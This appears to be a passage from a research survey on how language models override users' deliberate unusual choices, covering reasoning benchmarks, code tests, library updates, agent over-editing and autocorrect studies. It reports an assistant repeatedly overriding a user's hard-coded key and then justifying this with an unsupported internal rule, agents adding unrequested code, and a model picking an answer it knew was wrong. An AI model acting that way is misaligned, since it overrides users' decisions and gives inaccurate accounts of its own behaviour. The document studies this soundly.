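Qwen3-235B scored much lower with reasoning than without it, dropping from 34.8% to 5.9% in English. The smaller Qwen3-30B dropped from 27.0% to 11.1%, and both models also did worse with reasoning in Chinese. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 18.5% in English, compared with 37.8% for its non-reasoning model V3. Not all reasoning models scored this low. GPT-5 at high effort scored 60.0%, and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B scored 65.9%.

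This type, which accounts for 45 of the 506 English questions, also lowers the overall scores of the Qwen reasoning models. Without it, Qwen3-235B's advantage from reasoning would grow from about 14 points to 18.

A model can score low here even when it points out the mistake. One question describes a cup of water that weighs 150 grams, or 100 grams after someone pours out two-thirds of the water, and asks for the weight of the empty cup. The answer is 75 grams, but the choices are 25, 35, 45 and 55. Claude Opus 4 worked out 75, said there might be an issue with the problem, and then chose 45 as "a reasonable middle value". Zhang and colleagues list this as a failure. The choice was wrong, but a user who read the whole answer would have learned that the question was faulty.

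### Unusual conditions inside familiar problems

Reasoning usually made results worse on ReasoningTrap, the set of altered problems built by Jang and colleagues. Its 164 items are 84 mathematics problems and 80 puzzles based on ten ideas. For the mathematics, one language model wrote five variants of each original problem, a stronger model filtered them, and a person with mathematical expertise checked those that remained, leaving 84 of the 1,100 variants.

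The puzzles look like famous brain-teasers but have trivial answers. In one, the task is to measure 3 gallons with a set of jugs that includes a 3-gallon jug. Another resembles the well-known puzzle about a full hotel with infinitely many rooms, but it describes a parking garage with infinitely many spaces that is only partly full, so the attendant can send a new car to an empty space. In a third, based on the rabbit puzzle behind the Fibonacci numbers, the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so the population never grows. A reasoning model changed this to "temporarily infertile" and worked out the usual growing sequence.

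The main score counts only attempts where the model seemed to understand the altered condition. If 80 of 100 attempts pass this comprehension check and 40 of those 80 are correct, the score is 50%.

The next table gives these scores without and with reasoning. The last two columns cover altered problems from the AIME competition and from MATH500, a collection of mathematics problems. The DeepSeek and QwQ rows compare a reasoning model with the model it was built from, and the other rows compare two modes of the same model.

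| Models | Puzzles | AIME | MATH500 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-235B | 74.2 → 38.5 | 46.2 → 24.1 | 55.5 → 27.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.3 → 38.3 | 45.1 → 33.3 | 50.5 → 34.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 66.2 → 51.7 | 54.7 → 49.1 | 60.7 → 48.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.0 → 65.9 | 57.8 → 57.0 | 41.5 → 40.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.1 → 69.4 | 58.6 → 50.5 | 56.6 → 56.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 40.9 → 39.1 | 59.1 → 49.2 | 56.0 → 47.6 |

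No score in the table rose with reasoning, but the size of the loss varied widely. Qwen3-235B lost about half its accuracy on the puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost less than a point on both the puzzles and MATH500, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost about a point on each set of mathematics problems. Each figure has a margin of error of 3 to 8 points, so the smallest differences mean little.

Model size had no consistent effect. Among the Qwen2.5 models without reasoning, the score on altered AIME problems rose from 40% at 1.5 billion parameters to 63% at 7 billion, but was 58% to 59% in the larger versions. With reasoning, Qwen3-235B scored below the smaller Qwen3-32B on both sets of mathematics problems and about the same on the puzzles.

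The comprehension check is looser than its name suggests. GPT-4o-mini compared the start of each solution with a reference solution and passed it if any of the steps were similar. A solution can therefore pass without accounting for the altered condition. But the main result does not depend on the check, because Qwen3-235B's accuracy on the puzzles still falls from 64.5% to 38.0% when all attempts are counted.

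The answer key contains mistakes too. One of the published examples asks for the real solutions of

(x² + 2x + 1) / (x² − 1) = 2

and gives 3 and −1. But −1 makes the denominator zero, so the only solution is 3. The key would mark a careful model wrong on this problem, and careful checking is what reasoning is supposed to provide. When *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering* (2026) reused the set, its authors removed items with unclear answers and near-duplicates. They kept 52 of the 84 mathematics problems and 33 of the 80 puzzles. Faulty items could account for some of the small differences in the table, but probably not for a loss of 36 points.

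Telling the model that there were no typos helped about as little on the altered MATH500 problems as on the AIME ones. The three hints raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 35% to between 38% and 47%, compared with 88% on the original problems. Jang and colleagues describe two patterns besides input distrust. In "interpretation overload", the model keeps reinterpreting a plain condition, and in "partial instruction attention", it follows only some of the instructions.

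They also measured when models fell back on the familiar solution, by checking whether each paragraph of reasoning was closer to the solution of the original problem or the altered one. Accuracy held up until about 40% of the paragraphs resembled the original solution, then dropped sharply. Reasoning models that reached a wrong answer often began with the problem as written, but their reasoning grew closer to the original solution as it went on.

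### Why reasoning helps in one test and hurts in the other

Inverse IFEval and ReasoningTrap, both from 2025, tested versions of Qwen3-235B. Reasoning raised the model's overall score by 14 points on Inverse IFEval but lowered its puzzle score by 36 points on ReasoningTrap. Both results can be right because the tests present the unusual request differently.

Most Inverse IFEval questions state the odd demand openly. An instruction to include exactly two typos can hardly be an accident, and it doesn't resemble a familiar problem with a different answer. A model that reasons can list the requirements, draft an answer and check it. ReasoningTrap instead puts the odd condition inside a problem that otherwise closely matches a famous one. The longer a model works on it, the more chances it has to recall the usual solution and explain away the condition that rules that solution out.

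Some of the suspicion is reasonable, because few people need help measuring 3 gallons with a 3-gallon jug, and someone who sends that puzzle may well have copied it wrongly. In the noisy-channel formula, the trivial version has a low prior, which makes a slip more plausible. Jang and colleagues accept that attributing an odd condition to a user's error is "not inherently incorrect". The formula doesn't justify assuming a slip in the Tower of Hanoi case, though, because hardly anyone would rule out that puzzle by accident.

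A user's port number could fall on either side of this divide. "Use port 5433" is an open instruction, while a 5433 in an otherwise standard configuration file is more like an altered condition in a familiar puzzle. Neither test included cases like these, so the comparison is only a guess about how the results might carry over.

Some evidence also goes against this explanation. Inverse IFEval has its own disguised problems, the Instructional Induction questions. In one, two friends run the length of a 400-metre path at different speeds, and the user asks how far each of them ran. The speeds are irrelevant, and both ran 400 metres. If reasoning generally led models into familiar solutions, it should have lowered scores on these questions. It did lower Qwen3-235B's English score, by about five questions out of 77. But it raised the same model's Chinese score and Qwen3-30B's scores in both languages.

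*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (August 2026) also found that reasoning helped with disguised problems. The researchers changed one condition in a scientific calculation so that the standard method no longer worked, and calculated in advance the wrong answer it would produce. Reasoning narrowed the performance gap between the original and altered tasks for every model but did not close it for any. In the clearest case, seven of the nine model set-ups returned exactly the predicted wrong answer. Reasoning reduced the problem without removing its cause, which was that the models did not check whether the standard method applied.

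The amount of reasoning alone does not explain these differences. When Jang and colleagues cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens and made it answer, its score on the altered AIME problems rose from 33% to 54%. But its score on the originals fell from 75% to 31%, so a developer could not apply this cutoff to every request without damaging ordinary work. By contrast, when they raised o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high, its score on the altered MATH500 problems rose from 39% to 53%.

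The style of reasoning may matter more than its length. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that models trained on other models' reasoning tended to work straight through counterfactual arithmetic problems, which depart from the usual rules. Making them backtrack and reconsider, such as by starting their reasoning with the word "Okay", improved performance by up to 60%. On simple questions about capital cities, the same models did better with short, direct reasoning but tended to reason at length. Their reasoning style seemed to depend on irrelevant features of the wording rather than the structure of the problem.

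### Worse at both kinds of error

With reasoning, Qwen3-235B more often failed to respect deliberate conditions in ReasoningTrap, and it also caught far fewer real mistakes in Question Correction. These results don't fit the explanation that reasoning simply makes a model more likely to treat its input as mistaken, because such a model would make more false corrections but miss fewer slips.

Both failures could come from a tendency to treat an unusual task as the usual version. Multiple-choice questions normally include a correct answer, and famous puzzles normally call for their famous solutions. A model with this tendency would pick an answer from a list with no correct answer, and would solve the Tower of Hanoi even when the user has ruled that out. If this explanation is right, reasoning led the model back to the most familiar kind of task without making it better or worse at judging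 what the user meant.

That conclusion rests on one model family and on two tests with very different formats. The multiple-choice format also pushes a model to pick an option. A better test would use the same unusual value in pairs of prompts, deliberate in one and accidental in the other. Neither ReasoningTrap nor Inverse IFEval does this. A model that never treated anything as a mistake could score perfectly on ReasoningTrap but would score zero on Question Correction.

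### Results from 2026

Nobody appears to have published ReasoningTrap scores for the leading models of 2026, so it is unclear whether current systems still show the large losses seen in the Qwen3 models. The closest substitute is *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), which compares riddles that need an inventive answer with versions that contain no trick, where the plain answer is correct.

| Model | Riddles with a trick | Riddles without one |
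|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 91.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.8% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.5% | 46.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 30.1% |

All four models answered the real riddles almost perfectly, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did nearly as well on the plain versions, which remove the trick. The others often still looked for an inventive answer. Claude Opus 4.6 is newer than GPT-4.1 and did slightly better on the real riddles but scored lower on the plain versions, though the margins of error overlap. Gemini's score on the plain versions rose by more than 40 points between versions 2.5 and 3.1. A newer model can therefore be much better at accepting the plain wording, but not every newer model is. These scores don't compare the same model with and without reasoning, so they can't show whether reasoning caused the failures.

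For openly stated instructions, Bytedance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) gives newer scores on the original test, Inverse IFEval: 80.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, 80.3% for Seed1.8, 78.9% for GPT-5 at high effort and 70.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. ByteDance researchers helped create the test. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 5 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got 75.3% in the same comparison. This is a much smaller gain than Gemini made on the riddles without a trick. The model card gives only overall scores, which combine following odd instructions with catching real mistakes, so a higher score could come from fewer false corrections, fewer missed mistakes or both.

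## How does it show up when models write and edit code?

Code is a good place to look for overwritten choices, because a programmer can state an unusual choice exactly and a computer can check whether the result respects it. In the best-known experiment, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues swapped the names of two built-in Python functions at the top of a program and tested whether language models would write the rest to match (*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, 2023). McKenzie and colleagues cite this experiment as an example of inverse scaling.

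### Swapped functions

One of their examples starts like this:

```
len, print = print, len
def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

Normally, `len` returns the length of an object and `print` displays a value. The first line swaps the two names, so the correct way to finish the function is `len(print(x))`. The usual code, `print(len(x))`, would now display x and then crash. Python lets programmers redefine built-in functions, and some popular libraries do, though hardly anyone would swap these two in real work.

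The researchers took 1,000 functions from 559 public code repositories. For each one, they picked two built-in functions that it used and added a line swapping them. This made the original code after that line wrong, so they also prepared a correct version with the two names swapped. They then compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the two versions.

Every model tested this way preferred the wrong version every time, scoring 0% where guessing would give 50%. Size could therefore affect only how strongly a model preferred the wrong code. In OpenAI's original GPT-3 models, the preference grew with each increase in size. It also tended to grow in Meta's OPT models and in InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with post-training. InstructGPT preferred the wrong code more strongly than plain GPT-3 did. In the CodeGen models, which specialize in code, the preference changed little with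 size but was stronger in the versions with extra training on Python. The preference weakened with size in OpenAI's Codex, though Codex came in only two sizes, and Google's FLAN-T5 showed no clear trend.

The chat models of the time did not output their probabilities, so Miceli-Barone and colleagues showed them both versions and asked which was correct. Two Claude models chose correctly 10% to 18% of the time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did so less than 4% of the time. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, so the models were consistently picking the usual code. In a few separate conversations, GPT-4 didn't find the solution even after several rounds of hints.

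These failures can't come from sound judgement about what the programmer meant. A programmer can mistype 5433, but is very unlikely to accidentally write a line that exchanges two functions. In the noisy-channel formula, the probability of such a slip is close to zero, so the exchange is almost certainly deliberate even if its prior probability is very low.

### Swapped operators in newer models

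Nobody seems to have published a rerun of this exact test on recent models. The closest successor, *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), gave eleven models programs in a small C-like language, along with its complete rules. The models had to work out the final value of every variable. In one version of the language, the researchers swapped plus with minus, multiplication with division, "less than" with "greater than" and several other pairs. In another, they replaced the familiar symbols with characters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which models have rarely seen.

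In both versions, the model must look up what each symbol means. Only the swapped version also requires it to ignore a meaning it already knows, so the difference in results roughly measures how much that prior knowledge interferes. The table shows the percentage of programs for which selected models got every value right. The short programs have a median of 19 lines, and the long ones about 800.

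| Model | Programs | Usual symbols | New symbols | Swapped symbols |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B, step by step | Short | 75 | 56 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | Short | 93 | 72 | 21 |
| o3-mini | Short | 100 | 84 | 41 |
| GPT-5-mini | Short | 99 | 94 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Short | 100 | 94 | 97 |
| GPT-5-mini | Long | 51 | 23 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Long | 69 | 49 | 26 |

Most models did much worse with swapped symbols than with new ones. The effect of the prior may be even larger than the table suggests, because models split the new symbols into more tokens, which put those symbols at a disadvantage. Most models could match individual rules to plain-English descriptions almost perfectly, so trouble reading the rules probably doesn't explain the poor results with swapped symbols. Asking Llama to work step by step raised its score with the usual symbols from 29% to 75%, but its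 score with swapped symbols stayed at 3% to 4%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the swap almost perfectly in short programs, so the failure isn't universal, but in long programs the swap lowered its score from 69% to 26%. Part of this larger drop is due to length, because one lapse anywhere can spoil the final values, and a typical long program carries out 86 assignments (steps that give a variable a value), compared with 9 in a typical short one. If the swap had caused lapses at the same rate per assignment in both, the score on long programs would have dropped only to about 52%. Lapses were therefore probably more frequent per assignment in the long programs, which also have more complicated expressions.

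The table uses one of two formal notations for the rules. With the other, Gemini scored 39% on long programs with swapped symbols. The reasoning model QwQ-32B got 71% of the short swapped programs right with the table's notation but 7% with the other. How well some models override a symbol's familiar meaning therefore depends heavily on how the prompt presents the new one.

Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, gave open-weight models the simpler task of predicting whether a program would run and, if not, which rule it broke. On short programs, median accuracy fell by 19 points with swapped symbols and by 32 points with new ones. In the earlier test, swapped symbols had caused the larger drop.

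The kinds of error in the programs may explain this. A sixth of the programs were valid, and the rest were split evenly among five errors. Two involved the commands "break" and "continue", which the new-symbol version disguises but the swapped version leaves unchanged. The swap changes the symbol involved in only one of the five errors, division by zero. A model that ignored the swap in the division-by-zero programs and did everything else correctly would lose about 17 points, and the three best models lost 18 to 27.

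### Libraries that changed after training

Programmers rarely swap plus and minus, but they often use a software library that has changed since the model was trained. The model knows the old way to call a function, so the correct new way may look like a mistake. Bae and colleagues invented their changes to Python, whereas Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, collected 270 real updates to eight Python libraries, all from versions released after December 2023. Of these, 45 withdrew or discouraged a function and recommended a replacement, 128 changed an existing function, and 97 added a new one.

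The 11 models were trained on data from before the updates. In the first test, each model received a short notice of an update, such as that `scipy.histogram` was no longer available and `numpy.histogram` should replace it. It then had to write a sample program using the update. On average, 74.64% of the programs at least attempted to use it, and 42.55% of those ran without an error. When the researchers also supplied the full documentation, these averages rose to 92.87% and 66.36%.

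The second rate leaves out programs that ignored the update, so it overstates how well the models did. The published counts for all 2,970 attempts imply that, when the model had only the notice, about 34% of programs both used the update and ran. With the documentation, about 58% did. Documentation helped partly because a short notice may not include how to call a new function, so the model has to guess.

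Ashik and colleagues then asked the models to reason before writing the program, and afterwards to check it for the old function and invented settings and rewrite it if they found either. The average share of adopted programs that ran rose from 66.36% to about 74%. The paper gives this gain as 11.33%, which is a relative increase, equal to about 7.5 percentage points. Most of the gain came from the final check. For example, on newly added functions, the largest DeepSeek-R1 model tested gained nothing from the instruction to reason first, but rose from 47% to 79% with the check.

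Changed functions were the hardest kind of update. Even with documentation, only 58.19% of the programs that adopted such a change ran. The function often keeps its name while one of its *parameters*, the settings passed to it, changes. This resembles port 5433, which is one unfamiliar value in mostly familiar connection code.

However, a program can fail even when the model hasn't gone back to its old habit. Of the 976 programs that still failed after the final check, 781 used the update but did not run, and the other 195 did not use it at all. The researchers used another language model to sort the failures by cause, and its labels matched human labels on 45 of 50 examples.

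| Failure | Share of its group |
|---|---:|
| **Update not adopted (195 programs)** | |
| Left out the required change | 42.1% |
| Used only the old function | 16.4% |
| Mixed old and new functions | 12.3% |
| **Update adopted, but program failed (781 programs)** | |
| Wrong parameters | 26.6% |
| Assumed behaviour the function does not have | 16% |
| Error unrelated to the update | 47.9% |

Only about 56 programs, or 6% of all failures, clearly went back to the old function, alone or in a mixture. Some omissions were also reversions. For example, when asked to use the new function `numpy.unique_values`, GPT-4o mini called the older `numpy.unique` and used the new name only for a variable. But counting every omission as a reversion would raise the total to only about 14%. Some of the wrong parameters may also have been old ones, but the categories don't record this. With newly added functions,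 most failures to adopt the update involved inventing a function rather than going back to an old one.

Old calls may be more common when nobody tells the model to check for them. The models were also small or old by current standards. The ten open-weight models had 1.3 billion to 34 billion parameters, and the only commercial one was GPT-4o mini. This was partly unavoidable because the researchers needed models that predated the updates, but the rates don't show how often a leading model of late 2026 would ignore a notice about a library released this month.

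### Usual problems and usual conventions

The habit can also affect a whole problem instead of a single function. In *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025) ran six models on 865 programming tasks and studied the 114 that every model failed. In 45 of those, they found that models had treated the task as a different kind of problem. One task was to decide whether a string of square brackets contains a valid sequence with one pair nested inside another. All six models took it for the familiar exercise of checking whether brackets balance, and their programs gave wrong answers. This looks like unnoticed substitution, similar to the familiar puzzle solutions in ReasoningTrap.

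A stronger model can also fail because it has learned more about good practice. One task was to go through all the addresses on a computer network. Networks usually reserve the first and last addresses for special purposes, and Claude Sonnet 4 left them out, as Python programmers normally would. Llama 3.3 70B included every address and passed. On this collection of 148 difficult problems, Llama failed 101 and Claude failed 109, although Llama did much worse on the other three collections. Sharifloo and colleagues attribute Llama's lead on the difficult problems largely to simpler, more literal readings of the prompt.

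It isn't clear that anyone made a deliberate choice in the network example, though it resembles a case where a model overruled one. Many tasks in that collection have vague prompts and very specific tests, so code based on a sensible assumption can fail. Someone scanning a real network might prefer Claude's version, but someone who had configured the addresses in an unusual way would need Llama's.

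### Reports from users

Complaints on user forums contain more natural examples, though they can't show how common the problem is. People usually post when something goes wrong, and they rarely include the full prompt.

*FALSE BUG*, a June 2025 post by a user of the code editor Cursor, describes a mistake by the editor's automatic reviewer, BugBot. The user's code called Anthropic's model `claude-sonnet-4-20250514`. BugBot reported the name as a bug, stating that "Claude 4" did not exist and that calls to it would fail, but the name was valid. The user guessed that BugBot ran on an older model that had not been given the current date. This fits the presumed typo, and the model may have ruled the name out entirely, as a spelling corrector does with a word missing from its dictionary. BugBot only flagged the name, so the user could dismiss the report. An assistant that silently replaced the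 name with an older model's could have left the program running on the wrong model.

Another user, who was writing code for `gpt-4o`, complained that an editor would not accept that the model existed. Switching the editor itself to GPT-4o apparently did not help. A model's training data can predate its public name, so GPT-4o may not have recognized its own. The complaint does not include the editor's output. If the editor objected to the name, this was a presumed typo. If it just kept writing an older name, this could have been an unnoticed substitution.

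The closest case to an overruled choice comes from a user of Google's AI Studio who was not a programmer. *AI Studio won't break it's prime directive!?* describes how the user wanted an API key, a kind of password for an online service, written directly into an app. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept replacing the key with `process.env.API_KEY`, which reads it from a setting stored outside the code. This is normally good practice, since anyone who sees the code can steal a key written in it. But according to the conversation the user posted, the setting did not exist where the app ran, so the change broke the app.

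When the user complained, Gemini attributed the change to a high-priority security rule and an internal "compliance check" that it said had corrected the code before the user saw it. This explanation is not evidence that either one exists, because a model explaining its earlier behaviour generates new text that fits the conversation and has no record of why it produced the earlier answer. Someone who replied to the post made the same point and tried a similar request in a different program. Gemini kept the hard-coded key there and recommended moving it, which is a good example of a flag.

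That test used different code and instructions, so it doesn't rule out the user's account, but it does suggest that Gemini had no absolute rule against hard-coded keys. AI Studio might have supplied its own instruction to use the external setting, which would make the case similar to Codex CLI rewriting code to match a project's guidelines. The user could not have told from the output whether there was such an instruction.

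Models sometimes alter a value through a copying fault rather than a preference for the usual value. In July 2026, the post *Cursor Agent drops repeated characters in words* reported that Cursor's agent turned the address part `tail112233ee` into `tail12233ee`. The shorter string is no more familiar, sensible or conventional than the original. A similar fault would turn port 5433 into 543. Familiarity may have contributed to two other examples, where `oos-linux` became `os-linux` and `tiann` became `tian`, but the dropped digit suggests a more general problem with repeated characters.

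The cause is unsettled. Cursor's staff blamed the models, saying the editor passes on their text unchanged. The user then ran two of the model families outside Cursor and counted no dropped characters in 125 attempts. That makes an error rate above about 2.4% unlikely under those conditions, but the user hadn't run the same test inside Cursor for comparison. Staff recommended having the agent copy the exact string from a file and check the result against it. This may help with a copying fault, but it would help less when the assistant reads the value correctly and then decides to replace it.

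### Edits that the task did not need

Stories like these don't show how often agents change things they should have left alone. That is easier to measure when the necessary change is known. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 working Python functions, so that undoing them never required changing more than two lines, and then asked models to fix the code. In one case, changing a single line would have fixed the function, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks that nobody had requested. The one-line fix and GPT-5.4's version both passed all five tests.

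Zhu and colleagues measured the excess by dividing the number of tokens a model changed by the function's length, then subtracting the share that the repair needed. The average excess was 0.195, or about 20 extra changes per 100 tokens. When they also asked the model to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average fell to 0.131 and the share of successful repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points. With that request, GPT-5.5's excess at high reasoning effort fell from 0.299 to 0.159. Neither larger models nor reasoning reliably reduced the excess, but training on smaller edits did.

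One plain sentence can therefore change how a model treats existing code. Without it, a model asked to fix a bug may also try to improve everything nearby. Models over-edited most when repairing code that selects part of a list, even though they fixed those bugs more often than most others. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a small error of this kind makes the surrounding code look suspect. If so, one real error could make an assistant more likely to overwrite the deliberate choices around it.

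In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (November 2026), Goel, Steenhoek and Hu studied agents working on whole projects. They examined 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and 6,728 successful patches (sets of changes) for SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 Python tasks from real projects. They divided each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, then removed one block at a time and reran the task's tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded.

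On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with about 14% in patches by the projects' own developers. Eleven models left significantly less unneeded code than the developers, four showed no clear difference, and three versions of Gemini Flash left more. The typical agent changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, but most of its extra edits were tests and documentation, which a reviewer may well want. The 11% and 14% averages give every patch equal weight, and many patches contain only one or two code blocks. Counting every block equally, about a quarter of the agents' code blocks and a third of the developers' were unneeded.

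Tests don't check everything, so a block they don't require may still matter. A language model therefore wrote short programs that ran the code with and without each of these blocks. Of the 3,559 agent blocks checked this way, 89% changed how the code behaved. In 35.5% of all the blocks checked, the change matched the developers' own solution, so the agent had probably done something necessary that the tests missed. Another 44.6%, or 1,586 blocks, added behaviour that the developers' solution did not have, which is roughly one unrequested change for every four patches.

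The comparison reverses if blocks that matched the developers' solution are counted as needed. The unneeded share falls to 7.5% for agents and 3% for developers, and 12 of the 18 models do worse than the developers while none does better. But this stricter check favours the developers, because any block of theirs that changes behaviour automatically matches their own solution, while an agent's equally reasonable alternative may not. If every change in behaviour counts as needed, the agents again do slightly better than the developers. Whether agents over-edit more than people therefore depends on whether the developers' solution is the standard.

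Agents wrote 83% of the unneeded code while making the fix and only 4% while exploring or debugging, so it was mostly part of what they presented as the solution rather than forgotten experiments. When asked to justify each block and drop any they couldn't defend, models found only about a third of the unneeded code, and around a third of what they dropped was needed.

On DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks in five programming languages, about 20% of the code blocks in an average agent's patch were unneeded, compared with 21% in an average developer's patch. Models that solved more of these tasks tended to leave more unneeded code, a pattern that did not appear on SWE-bench Verified.

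Unneeded edits include much more than overwritten values. GPT-5.4 could have added its 60 extra lines without changing any value the user chose. An agent that changed 5433 to 5432 while fixing something else would add just one block to Goel and colleagues' count, the same as a redundant check. The change would barely affect Zhu and colleagues' measure, because only one number changed. Neither study separates overwritten values from other unneeded edits, so the 11% is not an estimate of how often agents overwrite deliberate choices.

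## What has autocorrect taught about wrong corrections?

Phone keyboards routinely replace people's words, and researchers have counted how often the replacement is wrong. A version of the port problem arises at every word. Keyboard designers can set how probable a correction must be before the keyboard makes it, which the builders of AI assistants can't easily do.

### The correction threshold

A touchscreen keyboard combines two kinds of evidence. Its *touch model* gives the probability that someone aiming for a letter would hit a particular spot. Its language model, which is tiny compared with those behind AI assistants, gives the probability of each word in its context. The keyboard multiplies these probabilities, which applies the noisy-channel formula with the language model as the prior.

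*Effects of Language Modeling and its Personalization on Touchscreen Typing Performance* (Fowler, Partridge and colleagues, 2015) reports tests at Google of a keyboard that combines the position of each tap with a language model. It assumes that taps scatter around the centre of the intended key with a standard deviation of about 2 mm, on keys 6.16 mm wide. By those figures, a tap in the exact centre of a key is about 130 times as likely if the typist was aiming for that letter as if they were aiming for the one beside it. For a tap 1 mm inside the key's border with its neighbour, the ratio is only about 5. The language model can therefore easily override a sloppy tap, but it would have to favour another word by more than 130 to 1 to override a well-aimed one.

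The keyboard finds words in its vocabulary that roughly match the taps and calculates a probability for each. If the most probable word reaches a set threshold, the keyboard types it. Otherwise, it leaves the letters as they are. With a lower threshold, the keyboard fixes more slips but also makes more false corrections.

When Fowler and colleagues removed the threshold, the keyboard always typed its best candidate and changed more than 3.5% of all words from right to wrong. These false corrections made up nearly half of its remaining errors. Overall accuracy was highest with a threshold of about 0.6. The letters as typed were right about 62% of the time, so a replacement less likely than that to be right would usually have lowered accuracy.

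The researchers nevertheless chose 0.7, which slightly reduced accuracy but brought false corrections below 1% of words. They reasoned that someone who carefully hits every key strongly expects to see those letters, so changing them is worse than failing to fix a typo.

A large-scale test of the keyboard used simulated typists instead of recruited ones. A program retyped 1.2 million words of email by 45 employees of Enron, a company whose emails became public after a federal investigation, and scattered its taps at random around the right keys. Without correction, 38.4% of the words came out wrong. The keyboard reduced this to 5.7%, or to 4.6% when it also learned from each person's earlier emails. Personalization had a proportionally larger effect on false corrections, which fell from 0.70% of words to 0.39%. The general version made about 48 successful repairs for each false correction,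 and the personalized version about 88.

The simulated typists never misspelled a word, left out a letter or missed the space bar. Typos in the original emails also counted as intended words, so the writers might have welcomed some of the corrections scored as false. With personalization, accuracy fell slightly for three of the 45 people, all of whom had given the keyboard fewer than 1,500 words to learn from at the start.

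### What typists notice

Typists don't always catch a wrong correction, even when it happens in front of them. In *The Effects of Predictive Features of Mobile Keyboards on Text Entry Speed and Errors*, Alharbi, Stuerzlinger and Putze (2020) recruited 170 people online to copy 30 short phrases each on their own phones, and analysed data from 150 of them. The study used its own autocorrect, which replaced unknown words with similar ones from a 40,000-word dictionary. It made 1,238 corrections, of which 7% were wrong.

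Most of the wrong corrections involved names of people or companies, such as Diane, Doyle and Gallup. The dictionary came from Project Gutenberg, whose books are mostly old, which may be why it lacked these names. Some of the wrong corrections weren't strictly false corrections, because the user had made a typo and autocorrect chose the wrong replacement, as when someone who wanted "should" typed "sholid" and got "solid". The typed word was closer than the replacement to the intended word in only 52% of cases, so an undo button would have been the best remedy about half the time.

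Participants took an average of 5.5 seconds to fix a wrong correction. In 30% of cases, they noticed immediately and undid it with backspace. In 36%, they left it, either because they missed it or because they didn't care. Some may just have wanted to finish a task that paid one dollar, but they had the right phrase in front of them, and the new word appeared where they were typing.

Autocorrect made no significant difference to typing speed in this study. The paper reports a test statistic of 5.15, which would indicate a very reliable difference, but its stated p-value of .61 matches a statistic of 0.515. The decimal point was most likely misplaced.

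In *Auto-Cucumber* (2022), Alharbi and Stuerzlinger varied how often autocorrect failed. Twenty students, five per version, copied phrases with autocorrect that never failed, failed 10% of the time, or failed 20% of the time, or with no autocorrect. They rated their frustration before starting and after every five phrases. Perfect autocorrect was the least frustrating, while the 20% failure rate and no autocorrect were the most frustrating. Typing without autocorrect was also the most mentally demanding. In interviews, most participants accepted that autocorrect sometimes fails, although one recalled it changing "dear" to "dead" in a message to a family group.

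These results suggest that people would rather have imperfect autocorrect than none, but the evidence is weak. The statistical test treated all 140 ratings as independent, although each person gave seven, so it overstated how certain the differences were.

Banovic, Sethapakdi and colleagues (2019) modelled expert typing in *The Limits of Expert Text Entry Speed on Mobile Keyboards with Autocorrect* and concluded that experts also type more slowly than they could, to avoid mistakes that autocorrect could fix. So even a highly accurate autocorrect adds less speed than its accuracy would suggest.

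A keyboard can instead suggest words for the user to choose, which avoids false corrections but takes attention. *Typing Efficiency and Suggestion Accuracy Influence the Benefits and Adoption of Word Suggestions* (Roy, Berlioux and colleagues, 2021) found that very accurate suggestions made people faster on phones and tablets but not on desktop computers. In the 170-person study, words picked from the suggestion bar took about two seconds longer to enter than the average word, though people tended to use the bar for slightly longer words.

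A keyboard can also correct a word but show the change and make it easy to reverse. The tablet keyboard in *WiseType* (Alharbi, Arif and colleagues, 2019) underlined its automatic corrections in grey, and tapping an underlined word opened a menu with the original spelling and other options. Twelve people typed 19.9 words a minute with it, compared with 16.8 on a conventional keyboard, and their average error score fell from 4.52 to 1.42.

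On each keyboard, about a fifth of the automatic corrections were wrong, so WiseType's advantage did not come from correcting more accurately. It may have come from WiseType's grammar checking rather than the grey lines, because the researchers had planted grammar mistakes in half of the phrases, and the conventional keyboard did not mark those mistakes.

### Names marked as mistakes

False corrections mostly affect people who use words missing from the software's dictionary, and for many people those words include their own name. I Am Not A Typo, a British campaign, tested the names given to at least three babies in England and Wales in 2021. Cambrian News reports that Microsoft's English (UK) dictionary marked 5,492 of the 13,532 names (41%) as possible mistakes. It flagged Esmae, a name given to 2,328 girls between 2017 and 2021, but accepted Nigel, which was given to 36 babies in the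 same period. Accepting Nigel was reasonable because many older people have that name, but the dictionary lacked newer names such as Esmae.

The 41% is a share of names rather than children, so a name given to three babies counts as much as one given to three thousand. Rare names are also the most likely to be missing from a dictionary. The dictionary marked seven of the 100 most common girls' names in Wales and six of the 100 most common boys' names. The proportion of children with a marked name was therefore probably far below 41%.

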